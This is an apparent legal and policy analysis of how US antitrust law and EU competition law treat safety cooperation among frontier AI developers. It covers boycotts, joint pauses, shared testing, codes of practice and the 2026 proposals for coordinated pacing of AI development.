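The companies in the Fashion Originators' Guild designed and made women's dresses. Competitors legally copied their designs and sold the copies for less. The members considered this unfair and refused to supply shops that stocked copies. More than 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate. The Guild sent shoppers into stores to look for copies, held hearings, and fined members who supplied a blacklisted shop.

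The FTC ordered the Guild to stop, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 1941. The Guild had wanted to prove that copying harmed the trade, but the Court said companies would have no right to combine to suppress copying even if it were illegal in every state. The FTC had brought the case under Section 5, so by upholding the order the Court treated the Guild's campaign against unfair competitors as an unfair method of competition.

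If the main developers and their cloud suppliers agreed to cut off a company that ignored their safety code, they would face the same objection, however poor that company's testing was. Since a 1985 decision, courts have automatically condemned boycotts mainly when the group has market power or controls something competitors need, and computing power could well count as something they need. A cloud supplier can still decide on its own not to serve a careless developer, and the insurer in the eight-week case can make compliance with a code a condition of its contract.

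### Engineers who refused to bid

The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would tempt engineers to skimp on their designs and so endanger the public. In Professional Engineers (1978), the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It refused to consider whether the argument was true, because Congress had chosen competition and only Congress could make an exception.

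Developers who agree to slow down on the grounds that competition makes them reckless are making the same argument as the engineers. They could reply that the society's ban covered every project, however simple, while a pause might apply only to a model that had failed a particular test. A narrower agreement is easier to defend, but developers would still be justifying it by safety rather than by better competition.

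The Court accepted that some professional rules can promote competition. A common test with published results could do so, because insurers could compare models more easily and no developer would have to delay a launch.

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, takes a more favorable view of safety agreements. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and competition. He thus treats safety as a competitive benefit, the kind of justification *Professional Engineers* seems to require. But the developers would need evidence that their agreement made a catastrophe less likely.

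### Lower and higher antitrust risk

| Form of cooperation | Risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared test methods** | Low | Each developer still decides what to release and when |
| **Incident reports** | Low | They can leave out prices, customers and launch plans |
| **Open technical standards** | Usually low | Outsiders can take part, and compliance is voluntary |
| **Agreed release dates** | High | Developers stop competing on speed |
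| **Joint pauses** | High | A court may see an agreement to limit output |
| **Refusing to deal with companies that do not comply** | High | It is a boycott |

The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems for companies. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that this reasoning extends to reports of model vulnerabilities and misuse, but not necessarily to discussions of capabilities, training investment or release timing.

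Frontier AI developers already cooperate on safety to some extent. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have excluded unreleased models for fear of regulators. Six large companies also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with a voluntary arrangement for sharing safety information.

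Writing a technical standard becomes riskier when a few companies control the result. In the early 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of an influential safety code. They argued that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes, and steel companies recruited 230 new members to the association that wrote the code. A proposal to allow plastic pipes lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to shield the leading steel company from antitrust liability for packing the meeting.

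A delay is easier to defend if it is part of useful joint work. For example, courts may allow two developers who are testing each other's unreleased models to agree not to launch them until the tests are finished, if the testing reasonably requires that restriction. An agreement simply to wait eight weeks lacks this justification. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that developers had put themselves in a difficult position by calling for a slowdown, when they could have emphasised joint safety protocols, with slower releases as a consequence.

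A developer that slows down on its own has not made an agreement. Felstead applies this distinction between acting alone and agreeing with a competitor to OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but the other company would presumably have to agree to the assistance.

### Agreements between competitors in the EU

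Article 101(1) of the EU treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, and fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover. Article 101(3) exempts agreements that improve products or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave real competition in place.

A safety agreement has a clearer legal basis under this exception than under American law. In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement by companies that made more than 90 percent of Europe's washing machines to stop making the least efficient ones. The Commission counted buyers' lower electricity bills and the reduction in pollution as benefits. Developers could compare that agreement with one not to sell models that fail a test for dangerous capabilities.

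The comparison is limited because the Commission could measure a washing machine's electricity use, whereas an AI test may miss a danger or find one that barely exists in practice. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, benefits to society count only if the people who receive them substantially overlap with the customers in the market concerned. Developers could argue that this overlap exists because an attack on the power grid would harm their customers, such as insurers, along with everyone else.

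A code must not limit how careful its members may be. German carmakers cooperated on cleaning diesel exhaust and then agreed not to clean it better than the law required, although they had the technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. An agreement among AI developers to test for at least four weeks could protect the public, but if they also agreed not to advertise longer testing, they would have less reason to do it.

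Independent experts drafted the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI under the AI Act, with comments from developers, researchers and civil society groups, so it differs from a private agreement among competitors. The Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter covers safety frameworks, model evaluations, outside assessment and incident reports. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

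The code is more like the 1940 coal arrangement than the poultry code because a public authority assessed it against statutory duties. Each developer reports to the Commission's AI Office and makes its own launch decisions. The code therefore gives developers a common standard without requiring them to agree on release dates.

### Guidance, review letters and exemptions

In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examine fourteen forms of cooperation under EU law, from information exchange and standard-setting to a promise to share exceptionally large profits. They would redesign each agreement so that it either stays outside Article 101(1) or qualifies under Article 101(3). That approach needs no new law, but companies must judge for themselves whether an agreement complies. Since 2004, the Commission has not approved agreements in advance, although it can give informal guidance on new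 questions. Hua and Belfield acknowledge that uncertainty alone may discourage companies from cooperating.

Felstead wants American authorities to reduce that uncertainty. The quickest way would be to issue new guidelines that protect safety research, replacing the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors that the agencies withdrew in December 2024. The agencies asked for public comments in February 2026. By July they had issued no replacement, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

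Developers can also describe a particular plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Felstead considers this more onerous than general guidance. A letter about one joint test could also be out of date by the time the next generation of models is released.

The main weakness of both is that agency guidance does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can claim triple damages. Mondaq expects courts to find it persuasive at most. This is already a practical problem. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a lawsuit filed in the third quarter of 2026 accuses leading developers of coordinating to slow AI progress.

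Congress could give stronger protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees qualifying joint research projects a rule-of-reason review and can limit damages to the actual loss. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect a joint pause. Felstead proposes extending it to pauses with a demonstrable link to a safety risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. The process would have to be transparent, temporary and open to review. His other model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts the exchange of cyber threat information from antitrust law.

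These proposals deal well with information sharing. A pause is harder to regulate, because the companies that want it would also supply most of the evidence of danger. An outside body would have to confirm the danger and decide when the pause ends, or developers could prolong it to save money.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though several wanted guidance. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another cited Professional Engineers and warned that if agencies weighed safety against competition, they might later weigh many other social goals too. A third preferred direct regulation because developers' own incentives had failed. The third objection is the strongest if a government can write the rules. As long as Congress has not passed any,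 guidance on shared tests and incident reports is worth having and would have little downside.

### The calls for a coordinated pace

*Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2 September 2026) reported that Google DeepMind and Anthropic wanted industry-led standards, developed alongside government oversight, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Leading companies were also calling for more coordination on the pace of development.

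Ten days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed embedded evaluators first, then coordination between companies on the pace of development, and finally international cooperation. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that he wanted enough time for testing and safeguards, not a moratorium. He asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

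The leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the plan within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). But OpenAI did not think it needed a waiver for the safety talks it had been holding with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, NDTV Profit reported in *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI meant only that exchanging safety information required no waiver, since a shared limit on pace carries much more legal risk.

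Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not endorse the plan. According to Clubic, he argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models because customers won't buy a dangerous product. However, this incentive applies only to dangers customers can see.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson was sceptical, likening the combination of regulation and an exemption to "moat-digging" against new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who oversaw the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. He said the department was considering whether to update its 2014 cybersecurity guidance for AI, and that any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting. None had asked for one by 17 September, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

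*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators by 7 October. It describes their request as one for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond a waiver for certain conversations.

A narrower bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. It would give legal certainty to information sharing, which needs it less than any other kind of cooperation. Senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

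The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that companies claiming antitrust protection be required in return to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This would help smaller competitors, but the schedule would give companies a new reason to hurry their safety work.

As of early December 2026, neither American agency appears to have issued guidance on AI safety cooperation, and no European competition authority appears to have taken a public position on Amodei's plan.

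### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers of control: monitoring during training and use, internal teams that check the monitoring, outside auditors, and an independent committee of each company's board that reviews the audits. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

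Each company can carry out these controls without restricting anyone's output. The regular meetings need more care, because competitors who discuss standards may also discuss launch dates. Trump's support would not protect them. In a 1940 case, oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to raise prices argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity.

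### A code as evidence of honest practice

A code can influence an unfair competition case even if its members never punish anyone. Suppose both developers in the eight-week case had signed a code requiring an outside review before every release. If one then drops the review, its signature is evidence that it considered the review part of responsible practice, and the claimant doesn't have to ask a judge to invent a standard. If the claim succeeds, the court imposes the penalty, so the other members don't need to organize a boycott.

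A false claim about a code is easier to challenge. EU consumer law always forbids traders from falsely claiming to have signed one. A trader that says it is bound by a code and then breaks a firm commitment in it also misleads consumers if this is likely to affect their decisions. The FTC has used its deception rule against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a programme for transferring Europeans' personal data.

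A developer that never signed a safety code can object that its competitors wrote the rules. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) took that concern seriously in a 2010 case about a pharmaceutical association's code. It held that such a code may show what is usual in a trade, but that departing from it is not automatically unfair, because competition would suffer if whatever was usual became compulsory.

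Government lawyers may use a code too. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the Justice Department cited the White House accord in a memo on how companies should use AI and comply with existing laws. The memo does not concern unfair competition, but it shows how quickly a voluntary promise can become part of what officials expect of companies.

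Developers who write a code could make it too strict or too lax for their own benefit. A strict code might require expensive equipment that only they own, while a lax one would give them a defence in court. If the code required one week of testing, the developer in the eight-week case would say it had done everything the industry expected. A judge could prevent this by treating a breach as evidence against a signatory without accepting compliance as proof of care. Developers would then gain less by signing, and some might refuse or press for weaker rules.

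Judges should therefore look at how a code came about before relying on it. It deserves more weight if customers, independent researchers and small developers helped to write it, and if those who wrote it had to change their practices to comply. The EU code has a better claim to that weight than the White House accord because independent experts drafted it and outsiders could comment. The accord leaves six companies to set their own standards.
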